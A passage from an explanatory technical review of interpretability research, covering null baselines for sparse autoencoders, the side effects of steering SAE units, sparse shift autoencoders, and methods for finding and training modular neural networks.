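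Chanin's estimates of measurement noise also make the closest probing result hard to interpret. For probing with one unit, two single evaluations must differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, but 0.69 and 0.72 differ by only 0.03. With five units, the gap is 0.05, which is above the threshold of 0.012. A newer version of the probing test uses 113 datasets instead of five and lowers the threshold for one unit to 0.004, so it could compare the baselines more precisely.

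Causal editing is informative on only one of the three layers. An edit that changes nothing fails on the target fact but preserves the others, so it can score about 0.5. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen-decoder baseline reconstructed nothing and had chance-level probing accuracy, but still scored 0.485 on editing. The fully trained SAEs scored only 0.53 on the same model and 0.51 on the later Gemma layer. A baseline that matches these scores is therefore little evidence about what either SAE learned.

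### How much the frozen SAEs can still learn

When the decoder is frozen, the entire encoder is still trained, which on Gemma-2-2B means about 170 million weights (73,728 units with 2,304 each). Interpretability scores and sparse probing measure when each unit fires, and the encoder determines this, so the frozen encoder is the more relevant baseline for both. It does much worse, with only about 30% of its units having interpretability scores above 0.7, whereas the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90. The frozen encoder's probing score of 0.64 is close to the 0.65 that Karvonen and colleagues found for raw units in the same layer.

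Even so, some units with random encoder weights have clear descriptions. Korznikov and colleagues looked at the best of 200 sampled units and found examples in the frozen-encoder and soft-frozen SAEs that seemed to represent abstract concepts, such as future deadlines or quantities. A few convincing examples therefore do not show that an SAE has learned useful activation patterns.

The soft-frozen decoder also has considerable room to learn. At a cosine similarity of 0.8, a dictionary direction can take the form

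$$d = 0.8\,d_0 + 0.6\,v$$

where $d_0$ is its random starting direction and $v$ is any perpendicular direction of length 1. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02, so almost any feature is nearly perpendicular to $d_0$. The unit can therefore reach a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with it.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature has a chance below $10^{-315}$ of lying within the allowed range of any starting direction. This rules out a close match but not a partial one, and their results with tighter limits suggest that partial matches matter. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, the learned component can be at most 0.31, yet explained variance was 0.69 and the editing score was 0.68. Freezing the decoder completely lowered these to 0.43 and 0.56. The probing score hardly changed (0.64 against 0.67), as expected if it depends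 mostly on the encoder.

The team chose the soft-frozen baseline because ordinary SAEs seemed to learn most of their reconstruction through small adjustments. After 5% of training, a JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its dictionary directions had barely moved. After 10%, their similarities to the starting directions were concentrated near 0.8. But the measurements of how far directions moved cover only the first tenth of training. In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, 42% of the units in finished SAEs had a close match in an SAE with different random starting weights. Random directions would almost never match so closely, so training must have moved many units towards directions that depend on the data or the network.

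### What a null baseline can show

When a baseline matches a trained SAE's score, that score is no longer good evidence that the SAE has found learned features, though it may still have found some. A trained language model also has to distinguish its input tokens, so a unit for "trainers" could accurately describe the model's activations even if a random network has the same unit. Heap et al. and Korznikov et al. both present their results as criticism of the measures and do not claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models.

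The choice of baseline also determines what a difference in scores means. If an SAE scores higher on a trained network than on a random one, this may be because the trained network contains more information, as with the 94% and 84% probing accuracies. Freezing the encoder or decoder keeps the network the same and tests whether learning that part of the SAE improves the score. Neither comparison tests whether the language model uses a particular unit, because that requires intervening on the unit.

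Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three frozen baselines with the same data and settings as any new SAE, using several seeds and comparing each measure separately. Random networks are a more useful baseline when the concept depends on several tokens. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of chess-playing models, in which SAEs extracted meaningful structure much better from trained networks than from random ones. In chess, a fork depends on the positions of several pieces, so a unit that recognises one token cannot detect it.

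## Steering sentences with features that look disentangled

Steering a unit is a direct way to test what it does in a language model. Mueller and colleagues steered SAE units that each seemed to represent a single concept, and checked whether only that concept changed.

### Sentences labelled for four concepts

They wrote a grammar that generates sentences at random, and used it to produce 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing. Each sentence has a known value for four concepts:

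- **Voice:** active or passive
- **Tense:** present or past
- **Sentiment:** positive, neutral or negative
- **Domain:** news, science, fantasy or other

For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is an active, present-tense, positive sentence about science. By default, the concepts vary independently. To make them harder to separate, the team oversampled positive science sentences until the "positive" and "science" labels reached a chosen correlation, up to 1. The test sentences lacked this correlation, so a unit that had merged the two concepts would score lower on them.

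The team ran the sentences through Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained four types of SAE on the activations. They used ReLU SAEs, TopK SAEs, SpADE, which activates units according to the distance between the activation vector and learned points, and sparse shift autoencoders (SSAEs), which learn from differences between pairs of activation vectors. For comparison, they included linear probes, the models' raw neurons, an untrained SAE and public SAEs trained on ordinary text.

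### High disentanglement and low completeness

The first measure was the mean correlation coefficient (MCC). For each concept value, such as "science", it takes the unit that correlates best with the label in the training data and measures that unit's correlation on the test data. The MCC is the average of these correlations, and a perfect score is 1. Linear probes scored highest until the correlation between science and positive sentiment reached about 0.9. SSAEs and TopK SAEs generally did best among the unsupervised methods.

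All the SAE types had high disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness, but low completeness. Most units were therefore informative about only one concept, but each concept was spread across many units, as in feature splitting. When probes could use only a few SAE units, their accuracy generally improved little beyond about ten units, though for ReLU SAEs it was still rising at 50.

Based on these scores, Mueller and colleagues expected steering to be selective. They thought that if steering failed, it would probably be because one unit had too little effect on a concept that many units represent.

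### Independence and selectivity

To steer a concept value, they chose the unit that correlated best with that value and set the unit's activation to five times its maximum on the training data. They added back the SAE's original reconstruction error so that only the steered unit could change the model's behaviour. They then used linear probes on the final layer to measure how the log odds of every concept value changed. The log odds of a probability $p$ are $\ln(p/(1-p))$, so a rise in $p$ from 50% to 73% increases the log odds by about 1.

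The following invented results show how the scoring works. Each row gives the effects of steering one unit.

| Unit steered | Science | Positive | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | +2.0 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Positive | +1.0 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Past tense | +0.6 | −0.9 | +2.4 |

Write $S_{ij}$ for the change in value $j$ when steering the unit for value $i$. The two scores are

$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ij}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|S_{ii}|}{\sum_j |S_{ji}|}$$

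Selectivity divides a unit's effect on its target by the sum of its effects on other concepts. For the science unit, it is 2.0/(1.5 + 1.0) = 0.8. Independence divides the same effect by the sum of the effects that other concepts' units have on science, which gives 2.0/(1.0 + 0.6) = 1.25. Both sums leave out every value of the target's own concept, because a sentence that becomes more scientific has to become less like news.

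A score of 1 means that the side effects add up to as much as the main effect, and both scores can go higher. A unit with no side effects would have infinite selectivity. The scores depend on how many other values the researchers test. In this dataset, a sentiment value is compared with eight values of other concepts, so a unit that moved all of them as much as its target would have a selectivity of 0.125.

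The table gives the mean scores for SAEs trained at a low and a high correlation between science and positive sentiment.

| SAE type | Correlation | Independence, Pythia | Selectivity, Pythia | Independence, Gemma | Selectivity, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| TopK | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| TopK | 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
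| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.36 |

At low correlation on Pythia, the ReLU SAE has a mean selectivity of 0.29, which means that its side effects add up to about 3.4 times the main effect. These are spread over eight other values, so the average side effect is 43% as large as the main effect. The TopK SAE has a mean selectivity of 0.84, and its average side effect is about 15% as large as the main effect. Mueller and colleagues point out that the best individual scores are much higher than the means, so some concepts are easier to steer selectively. But the best selectivity for that TopK SAE is 1.01, so even in that case the side effects together are about as large as the main effect.

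The ReLU SAEs were hardly sparse, which may explain part of their poor performance. At low correlation, about 45% of their units were active on Pythia and 50% on Gemma, compared with 2.4% and 0.6% for TopK. But sparsity alone did not ensure high selectivity, as the TopK SAE on Gemma reached only 0.45. Raising the correlation in the training data had no consistent effect, lowering the TopK SAE's selectivity on Pythia but increasing it on Gemma.

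### How a disentangled unit can change several concepts

The disentanglement score tests the encoder, which determines when a unit is active, whereas steering uses the unit's dictionary direction. Suppose a unit has an activation of 1 on science sentences and 0 on all others, but its dictionary direction is

$$\text{science} + 0.5\ \text{positive}$$

The unit predicts science perfectly and carries no information about sentiment in the test data, so its disentanglement score is 1. Steering with it still adds positive sentiment, half as much as it adds science. An SAE could learn this direction from data in which science sentences are usually positive, because it fits a typical science sentence better than a direction for science alone would. But this can't fully explain the side effects, because they were also common when the correlation was only 0.1.

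Side effects can also arise after the steered layer. If a language model has learned from ordinary text that scientific writing often uses the passive voice, adding a direction that represents only science may also make the passive more likely. The side effect would then come from what the model learned, not from a fault in the SAE. The published scores do not include steering with supervised directions, such as those from a linear probe, so they do not show how selective steering could be at best on these models.

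*Look Before You Steer* (2026) proposes that steering a unit also activates its neighbours if its dictionary direction lies close to many others. Less steering is then enough to produce a behaviour when the neighbours promote it too, but steering could cause side effects if they represent other concepts.

### Effects that add up but still spread

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether units are disjoint, meaning that steering two together has the same effect as steering each separately and adding the results. In the invented example, steering the science and positive units together would change science by 2.0 + 1.0 = 3.0, positive sentiment by 1.5 + 1.6 = 3.1 and past tense by −1.0 + 0.6 = −0.4. The units are perfectly disjoint, although each changes all three values.

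The real units behaved almost exactly like this. Across several steering strengths, the sums predicted the joint effects with an R² of 0.98 to 1.00, even for SAEs trained on highly correlated concepts. Two units can therefore both change the same unrelated concept without interfering with each other.

For SSAEs, this result may follow from arithmetic alone, because the SSAEs and the probes both use final-layer activations. Steering adds a vector to the activations, and a linear probe's log odds are a weighted sum of those activations, so the effects of two steering vectors must add. The result is more informative for the other SAEs, which act on a middle layer followed by non-linear layers. Even for them, a high R² over a wide range of steering strengths mostly reflects the strongest interventions and could hide interactions between weak ones.

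If effects are additive and proportional to the amount of steering, it should be possible to cancel the side effects. In the invented example, applying the science unit at full strength, the positive unit at −0.62 and the past-tense unit at 0.57 would raise science by 1.73 and leave the other two values unchanged. But this requires first measuring the side effects on every concept that matters, and unmeasured concepts could still change.

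A correction derived from one set of sentences may also fail on others. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that an SAE unit's effects usually span several output directions. For units involved in operations such as copying a word from the prompt, the effect's direction tends to change with the word being copied.

### Strong interventions on simple sentences

Setting a unit to five times its maximum produces activations that may never occur on ordinary text. The probes learned from ordinary activations, so their readings may not match what a strongly steered model would write. Mueller and colleagues tried weaker steering in the disjointness test, but they report independence and selectivity only at five times the maximum.

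In one of the paper's examples of generated text, Gemma continued the opening "Once upon a time" while being steered towards science. Steering with a TopK SAE produced a story about a girl with congenital heart disease. With an SAE trained on data in which science and positive sentiment always occurred together, the girl was also "brave". This suggests steering had changed sentiment as well as domain, but a single pair of stories is weak evidence.

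The study uses two small language models and covers four concepts, each with a few distinct values, in short sentences generated from a grammar. Mueller and colleagues regard this as an idealised setting, since ordinary text contains many more concepts for an SAE to separate. They wanted to find out when and why steering fails, and leave the question of how often it fails to larger benchmarks. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) also reports that steering a single SAE unit rarely has a clean effect, and examines whether simple statistics about a unit could predict its side effects.

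### Input features and output features

Some steering may fail because researchers choose features by what activates them. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes input features, which detect patterns in the text, from output features, which have a recognisable effect on the model's output.

To tell them apart, they first convert a unit's dictionary direction into scores for every token in the vocabulary, using the model's own output weights. This gives a list of the 20 tokens that the unit seems to promote. The input score is the share of the unit's top-activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they strongly steer the unit while the model processes the neutral prompt "In my experience," and find the token on the list that the model now ranks highest. If this token has rank $r$ and probability $p$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens,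 the score is approximately

$$\left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The exact score subtracts the same quantity without steering, which is close to zero for a neutral prompt.

One unit in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 but an output score close to zero. Moderate steering had no visible effect, but strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A unit in layer 22 promotes "hair" and has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering this unit by the right amount produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

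Arad and colleagues scored 100 units from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Few units had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high in early layers and output scores were high in late ones, while units in the middle layers tended to score low on both. Even units that scored high on both often steered poorly. For example, steering with a unit that promotes "contact" made the model repeat "lenses", a word that often follows "contact".

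They then used the output score to choose units for AxBench, a steering benchmark that combines ratings for the presence of the concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction into a score from 0 to 2. The table shows results for two layers of Gemma-2-9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, original AxBench result | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| SAE, repeated without filtering | 0.29 | 0.39 |
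| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| LoRA (supervised fine-tuning) | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Prompting | 1.08 | 1.07 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement over the original result, but compared with their own unfiltered run, the score rose by 86% in layer 20 and only 21% in layer 31. The filtered average includes only concepts whose units passed the threshold, so comparing it with LoRA and prompting is not entirely fair. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cites a later study in which supervised labelling and selection of units brought SAE steering close to LoRA on a benchmark, but still below prompting.

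This distinction could explain the side effects in the four-concept study, because choosing units by their correlation with a label favors units that detect a concept. Mueller and colleagues therefore repeated the test with units chosen by gradient attribution, which estimates how much a unit's activation contributes to the final probe's output. The effects on the target concept were much larger, but selectivity and independence were generally slightly lower. Choosing units for their influence on one concept does not exclude units that also influence others. AxBench would not reveal this problem, because none of its three ratings measures changes in unrelated concepts.

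When a concept is split across several units, steering them together may strengthen the effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that selecting the units with the highest correlation-type scores is not the best choice. Units whose directions resemble a probe's direction for the concept tended to steer about equally well, so the paper suggests including these split features.

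### SAEs trained on paired differences

Instead of searching for better units in an existing SAE, Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations*, changed what the SAE learns from. An SSAE receives the difference between the activation vectors of two texts. For example, "pretty pink round matte frame" and "ugly grey round metallic frame" differ in three concepts but share their shape and object. If concepts are linearly encoded, the concepts that stay the same cancel out, leaving

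$$\Delta y = W\,\Delta z$$

where $\Delta z$ contains the changes in the concepts. The SSAE learns to reconstruct $\Delta y$ from a code with few non-zero entries. It needs pairs of texts but no labels for what changed.

As with Locatello and colleagues' pairs of images, a single change affects more units in a code that mixes concepts, for example at 45 degrees, than in one that separates them, so sparsity usually favours the correct directions. Joshi and colleagues prove that the dictionary then gives the true concept directions, apart from their order and scale, under these conditions:

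- The activations encode the concepts linearly, and no direction of a varying concept is a weighted sum of the others. The layer therefore needs at least as many dimensions as there are varying concepts.
- For each concept, every other concept changes in at least some of the pairs that keep it fixed.
- The sizes of the changes vary continuously.
- The SSAE has one unit for each varying concept, and its sparsity limit equals the true average number of changes.

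Without the sparsity limit, reconstruction guarantees the directions only up to an invertible mixture, so steering along any one learned direction could change every concept. Joshi and colleagues note that undoing the mixture requires pairs in which only one concept changes. Measuring and cancelling the side effects of separate units poses the same difficulty.

The condition that changes be continuous matters for concepts with only two values. Suppose every change in science or positive sentiment has size 1, up or down. When both change, one unit of the mixed, 45-degree code represents the sum of the changes and the other their difference, so one unit is always zero. The mixed code then has one non-zero entry, while the correct code has two. If both concepts change in more than half of the pairs where either changes, the mixed code is sparser overall, and training the SSAE would favor it.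 Continuous changes would almost never cancel exactly. The guarantee assumes continuous changes, so it does not cover the four-concept study, in which every concept has only a few distinct values.

Joshi and colleagues tested SSAEs on Gemma-2-2B with several sets of text pairs. On a word dataset with two correlated concepts, the SSAE had an MCC of 0.90, compared with 0.77 for a linear probe and 0.51 for a ReLU SAE. But each pair in that dataset changed only one concept, which makes separation easier. On text about refusing requests, the SSAE scored 0.62, compared with 0.61 for a public SAE and 0.90 for the probe.

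Their steering tests were more encouraging. Directions with a higher MCC generally pointed more closely towards the activations of texts in which only the target concept had changed. A direction for translating English into French, learned from words about occupations, worked well on words for household objects. When Gemma continued prompts about male-dominated professions, such as one about the CEO of a tech startup, the SSAE's gender direction produced female pronouns with less steering than the public SAE needed. Unlike the four-concept study, none of these tests measured changes in several unrelated concepts.

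In that study, the SSAEs' selectivity at low correlation was 0.29 on Pythia and 0.37 on Gemma, below the TopK SAEs on both models. The comparison isn't exact because the SSAEs used the final layer and the others a middle one. The SSAEs' MCC stayed steady even when science and positive sentiment were completely correlated, which Mueller and colleagues say the theory predicts. However, the guarantee cannot explain this result, because two concepts that always change together violate its second condition.

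The SSAE loss rewards accurate reconstruction and sparse codes, and training never involves steering the language model. Mueller and colleagues suggest that future methods could instead optimise directly for independence under intervention.

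## Looking for modules in networks and training for them

Side effects from a single unit matter less if they stay inside a group of units that does one job. Researchers have looked for such groups in ordinary networks and have also changed training to produce them. Most begin with structural modularity, which a program can measure from the weights alone, and then check whether the groups do separate jobs.

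### Clustering a network by its weights

In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021) measured structural modularity in image classifiers by treating their weights as a graph and looking for a way to divide it into 12 groups with a low normalised cut. In convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the whole image, each node was a channel, the output of one filter at every position.

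Finding the best division is too slow for any but tiny graphs, so they used an approximate method called spectral clustering:

1. Put the link strengths in a matrix $A$ and each unit's total link strength on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and compute $L = D^{-1}(D - A)$.
2. Find the 12 eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector assigns one number to every unit, and strongly linked units tend to get similar numbers.
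3. Use each unit's 12 numbers as coordinates and group the units that lie close together.

With 12 groups, dividing the normalised cut by 12 gives the average share of a group's link strength that goes to other groups. If the groups are equal and the network has no structure, this share is 11/12 and the normalised cut is about 11.

A network can have a lower cut simply because a few of its weights are large and the rest are near zero. To control for this, Filan and colleagues made 50 copies of each network with the weights shuffled within each layer, clustered the copies, and checked whether the original had a lower cut than all of them.

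### Small and large image networks

The table shows average results for networks after pruning, which removes the smallest weights until 90% are zero. MNIST contains handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero during training.

| Network | Cut, trained | Cut, shuffled | Below all shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
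| Fully connected with dropout, MNIST | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, MNIST | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG-16 with dropout, CIFAR-10 | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |

The fully connected networks were reliably more clustered than their shuffled copies, but the difference was small. Without dropout, on average about 74% of a group's link strength went to other groups, compared with 77% after shuffling and about 86% before training. The convolutional networks gave mixed results, and two of the three types in the table were less clustered than their shuffled copies.

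Filan and colleagues also tested six large networks that others had trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs. Five had lower cuts than all 100 of their shuffled copies, and the sixth, Inception-V3, had a lower cut than all but one. Some differences were small. ResNet-50 had a cut of 4.125, against an average of 4.185 for its shuffled copies, and the result was significant only because the copies hardly varied. Inception-V3 had the lowest cut of the six, 2.9, probably because its designers built it from parallel branches.

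A very low cut can also be misleading. Some networks trained with a squared penalty on the weights had cuts near zero because a few small groups of neurons had almost no links to the rest. Filan and colleagues thought these low values did not reflect most of each network, so they retrained the networks until the cut was clearly above zero.

The result also depends on the number of groups. An earlier version of the study, *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), used four groups and 320 shuffles. Without dropout, all ten networks trained on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) had lower cuts than all their shuffles, but of the ten trained on CIFAR-10, only one did, and five had higher cuts than all their shuffles. With two groups, no network trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST was significantly clustered.

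### Networks trained on random data

Training might produce clusters just by adjusting weights many times, whatever the data. Filan and colleagues tested this with 60,000 images of random pixels, each with a random label. The fully connected networks stayed at the chance accuracy of 10%. Before pruning, their average cut was 10.29, within the range for untrained networks. After pruning, it was 9.34, almost the same as the 9.33 for versions with shuffled weights. The distribution of weights therefore explains all the clustering in these networks.

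The result changed when the networks could memorise the labels. With only 3,000 random images and no dropout, all ten networks reached 100% accuracy, and all had lower cuts than their shuffled versions (8.75 against 9.15 on average). Clustering thus appears to accompany learning, even when the networks are only memorising arbitrary labels. Since the data contain no general concepts, the clusters in these networks cannot correspond to any.

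The evidence from random data is not entirely consistent. When the 2020 study trained 20 networks on the unlearnable images for 1,000 passes instead of 20, four had lower cuts than all their shuffles. The 2021 study repeated this with 12 groups and found none.

### Whether clusters do separate jobs

Filan and colleagues suspected that clusters form when a network can do several calculations independently. They placed two digits side by side and trained networks to give the last digit of their sum, so that one group of neurons could recognise the left digit and another the right. For comparison, they trained networks on two images of the same digit, where the answer was that digit. After pruning, the cut was 0.72 below the shuffled average for sums and 0.11 below it for matching digits. But with pictures of clothing, the difference was nearly the same for the two tasks (0.41 and 0.35).

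Another experiment gave less support to the idea that clusters specialise. The researchers mixed MNIST digits with pictures of vertical lines that the network had to count. If each kind of picture had its own group of neurons, the mixture should have produced a lower cut than either dataset alone. Without dropout, the mixture's cut was 7.96, between 7.36 for lines and 8.88 for digits.

These comparisons are indirect because they don't identify what a particular cluster does. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2021) started with the functions instead, keeping a trained network's weights fixed and learning a mask for each function that selects the weights it needs. This revealed specialised subnetworks, but the networks did not reuse them when the same function was needed elsewhere. For example, a network that adds two separate pairs of numbers would use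 one set of weights for the first sum and another for the second, so a researcher who understood the first set would still have to analyse the second separately.

Searching among learned features instead of neurons does not necessarily solve the problem. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) looked for modules in a graph of features and the interactions between them. One test used small networks that calculate with several known frequencies, which should interact little and so form separate modules. The algorithm mostly separated the frequencies in one hand-picked network after the researchers tuned a setting, but did not do so reliably in others.

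### Mixed units inside a module

A structural module can consist entirely of polysemantic units because the normalised cut measures only how much link strength crosses between groups. The constructed two-block code, for example, has a cut of 0 although all its units are mixed. In a larger network of linear units, a rotation can likewise mix the activations within one module without changing the output or adding links between modules, as long as the next layer's weights undo the rotation.

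Superposition can also occur inside a module. The two-unit layer for city names, dates and computer code could form a module in a larger network, and its first unit would still respond to all three features. A researcher could study the module separately but would still need to work out what its units represent.

Correlated factors make this more likely. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) measured how separate the circuits for different factors were in VAEs. For a standard VAE, the modularity score was 0.464 on 3D Shapes, where the factors are well separated, and 0.008 on SmallNORB, a set of photographs of toys. According to the study, high modularity does not guarantee disentanglement when factors are correlated, because well-separated circuits may each encode a mixture of those factors.

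### Training for a low cut

Filan and colleagues tried two ways to make networks more clustered. The first added the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues of $L$ to the training loss, since low values mean that the graph is easy to divide. In a small network trained on shrunken images of digits and then pruned, the cut fell from 7.11 to 5.51, and accuracy on new images fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the penalty lowered the cut without reducing accuracy, but only one of the ten networks had a lower cut than all its shuffled versions.

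The second method changed only the starting weights. Filan and colleagues randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, multiplied links between neurons with the same tag by 4.6, and multiplied all other links by 0.6. They then trained and pruned the network as usual. On MNIST, the cut was 5.75 instead of 8.88, with almost the same accuracy (98.3% compared with 98.4%). The method worked much less well in convolutional networks.

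The tags were unrelated to the digits, so a low cut produced this way is weak evidence that the groups have different functions. Training may later give them different functions, but a researcher would have to test for this separately.

In *Training Neural Networks for Modularity Aids Interpretability* (2024), Golechha, Cope and Schoots used a penalty called an enmeshment loss to discourage interaction between clusters. They reported that the clusters learned smaller, disjoint circuits (the parts of the network needed for a particular behaviour) for the image categories in CIFAR-10. In *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability* (2025), Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues continued the work with a "clusterability loss" and described ordinary trained networks as highly enmeshed. This is compatible with Filan and colleagues' results, since a network can be more clustered than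 its shuffled versions even when three quarters of its link strength crosses between groups.

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues narrowed their claim in a revised summary, reporting that the clustered networks still formed smaller circuits but did not show more task specialisation.

Circuits could shrink without specialising. Two fully connected layers of 64 units have 4,096 weights between them. If the units in each layer are split into four equal groups with no links between groups, only 4 × 16 × 16 = 1,024 weights remain, and each unit can depend on at most 16 units in the previous layer. But all four groups could still contribute to every category, with the final layer adding up their outputs. Someone studying a single category would then have fewer weights to trace but would still have to examine every group.

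### Brain-inspired modular training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, encourage modules by giving neurons positions in space. In a brain, a long connection takes up more space and energy than a short one, whereas in an ordinary artificial network a neuron's place in its layer makes no difference. Brain-inspired modular training (BIMT) charges each connection for its strength multiplied by its length:

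$$\text{loss} = \text{task error} + \lambda\left(\sum d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}| + y_*\sum |b_i|\right)$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the weight between two neurons in neighbouring layers, and $b_i$ is a neuron's bias. If $x$ is a neuron's horizontal position, from 0 to 1, the length of a connection is

$$d_{ij} = A\,|x_i - x_j| + y_*$$

The constant $y_*$ is the distance between layers, and $A$ determines how much sideways distance adds to a connection's length. With $A = 2$ and $y_* = 0.1$, a connection straight to the next layer has length 0.1, and one that crosses half the layer has length 1.1, so its penalty is 11 times as large for the same weight. If $A$ is 0, position no longer matters and the penalty becomes an ordinary L1 penalty on the weights.

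A useful neuron may start far from the neurons it must connect to, and small weight changes cannot move it. Every few hundred steps, BIMT takes the most strongly connected neurons in each layer and tests swapping each one, along with its connections, with other neurons in the layer. For each neuron, it makes the swap that most reduces the total connection penalty, if any does. Swapping leaves the network's output and normalised cut unchanged because the same neurons remain linked, but it affects later training by changing which connections the penalty discourages.

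In one test, the network received four numbers and had to calculate

$$y_1 = x_2^2 + \sin(\pi x_4), \qquad y_2 = (x_1 + x_3)^3$$

The first output depends only on $x_2$ and $x_4$, and the second only on $x_1$ and $x_3$. BIMT produced two modules, one for each output, with no visible connections between them. The network's average error rose from 0.0058 without BIMT to 0.0074 with it. For two other formulas the error increased more, about 8-fold and 11-fold, but stayed below 0.002. Accuracy on MNIST fell from 98.5% to 98.0%.

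The modules in this example do separate jobs because the outputs do not share inputs. But when Liu and colleagues trained a network to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59, it formed three modules that were 100% accurate together, and removing any one of them lowered accuracy to between 15% and 34%. The modules apparently contribute different evidence to the same calculation, so a researcher has to understand all three to explain an answer. Liu and colleagues compare them to voters in a majority vote, but if each module could find the answer by itself, the other two would still be right after one was removed.

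These modules also varied between training runs. Adding noise with a standard deviation of only 0.000001 to the starting weights changed much of the wiring after the second layer, although most modules stayed in the same positions.

BIMT does not always produce units with one meaning either. Liu and colleagues trained a small transformer to infer a multiplier from one example, such as 2 from the pair (0.3, 0.6), and apply it to a new number. The trained network had few active neurons, but pairs of them encoded the multiplier jointly and non-linearly, so no single neuron determined it. Liu and colleagues tested BIMT only on small problems and left language models to future work. Other researchers have trained language models with sparse weights but no penalty on distance.

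### Finding circuits in modular networks

Liu and colleagues expected BIMT to help other interpretability methods. Nainani (2024) tested this in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, using networks that classify MNIST digits. In one test, Nainani looked for the circuit that detects closed circles. An algorithm ran the network on a 3, replaced one activation with its value from an 8, and measured how close the output came to the output for the 8. The neurons in each layer whose replaced activations brought the outputs closest formed the circuit. In a second test, Nainani compared digits such as 4 and 9 to look for a straight-line detector.

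The table gives the remaining difference in the network's output, with 95% confidence intervals, and the sparsity of the circuit's weights in the circle test. Lower differences and higher sparsity are better.

| Training | Difference, circles | Difference, lines | Circuit sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.6% |
| L1 penalty only | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.5% |
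| No penalty | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% |

BIMT did best on both tests, but an ordinary L1 penalty gave most of the same improvement over the network with no penalty. BIMT and L1 were practically equal for straight lines. The measure does not adjust for output size, so part of the large gap between the penalized networks and the one with no penalty may arise because networks with smaller weights produce smaller outputs. BIMT also sped up the circle search by less than 2%, from 95.4 to 93.8 seconds, but its neuron swaps raised memory use during training by about half.

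Nainani trained one network with each method and computed the confidence intervals by resampling images, so the intervals do not measure variation between training runs. The tests also do not establish that the circuits detect shapes, because a neuron that distinguishes an 8 from a 3 in some other way would pass the circle test.

Nainani's main concern is that training for modularity may make neurons polysemantic. If the penalty removes so many connections that a few neurons must represent many features, training favors putting several features in each neuron. The circuit would then be smaller but harder to interpret.

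### Modules in agents that navigate

*Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) applied BIMT to reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards which actions to take. The agents moved through small grids, either to reach the correct one of two keys or to reach a goal while avoiding moving obstacles. One version of the obstacle task was three-dimensional. The networks had two hidden layers of 32 neurons.

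They replaced BIMT's connection penalty with its logarithm, which favours sparsity more strongly. Ignoring distance, L1 gives two weights of 1 the same total penalty as a single weight of 2. The new penalty, $\ln(|w|+1)$, totals 1.39 for the two smaller weights and 1.10 for the single larger one, so training favours concentrating strength in fewer connections.

As Soligo and colleagues increased the penalty, modules appeared for movement along different axes. One module, for example, connected horizontal coordinates to the actions for moving left and right. To find modules automatically, they started with a standard clustering algorithm and merged groups when this raised a combined score. The score rewards few links between groups and agreement with a second clustering based on which neurons are active together. On average, merging increased the first part of the score by 17% and the second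 by 34%. This is weak evidence that the new groups are more meaningful, because merging optimises that same score.

The interventions provide better evidence. Soligo and colleagues disabled one module at a time by setting all its parameters to −50, then recorded the agent's actions over 10,000 episodes. Disabling a module reduced up and down movements by 95% in one network for the key task, and forward and backward movements by 83% in a network for the three-dimensional task. In the obstacle tasks, agents succeeded less often after losing a module, but the share of their actions that ended in failure did not increase, so the remaining modules could still produce sensible actions.

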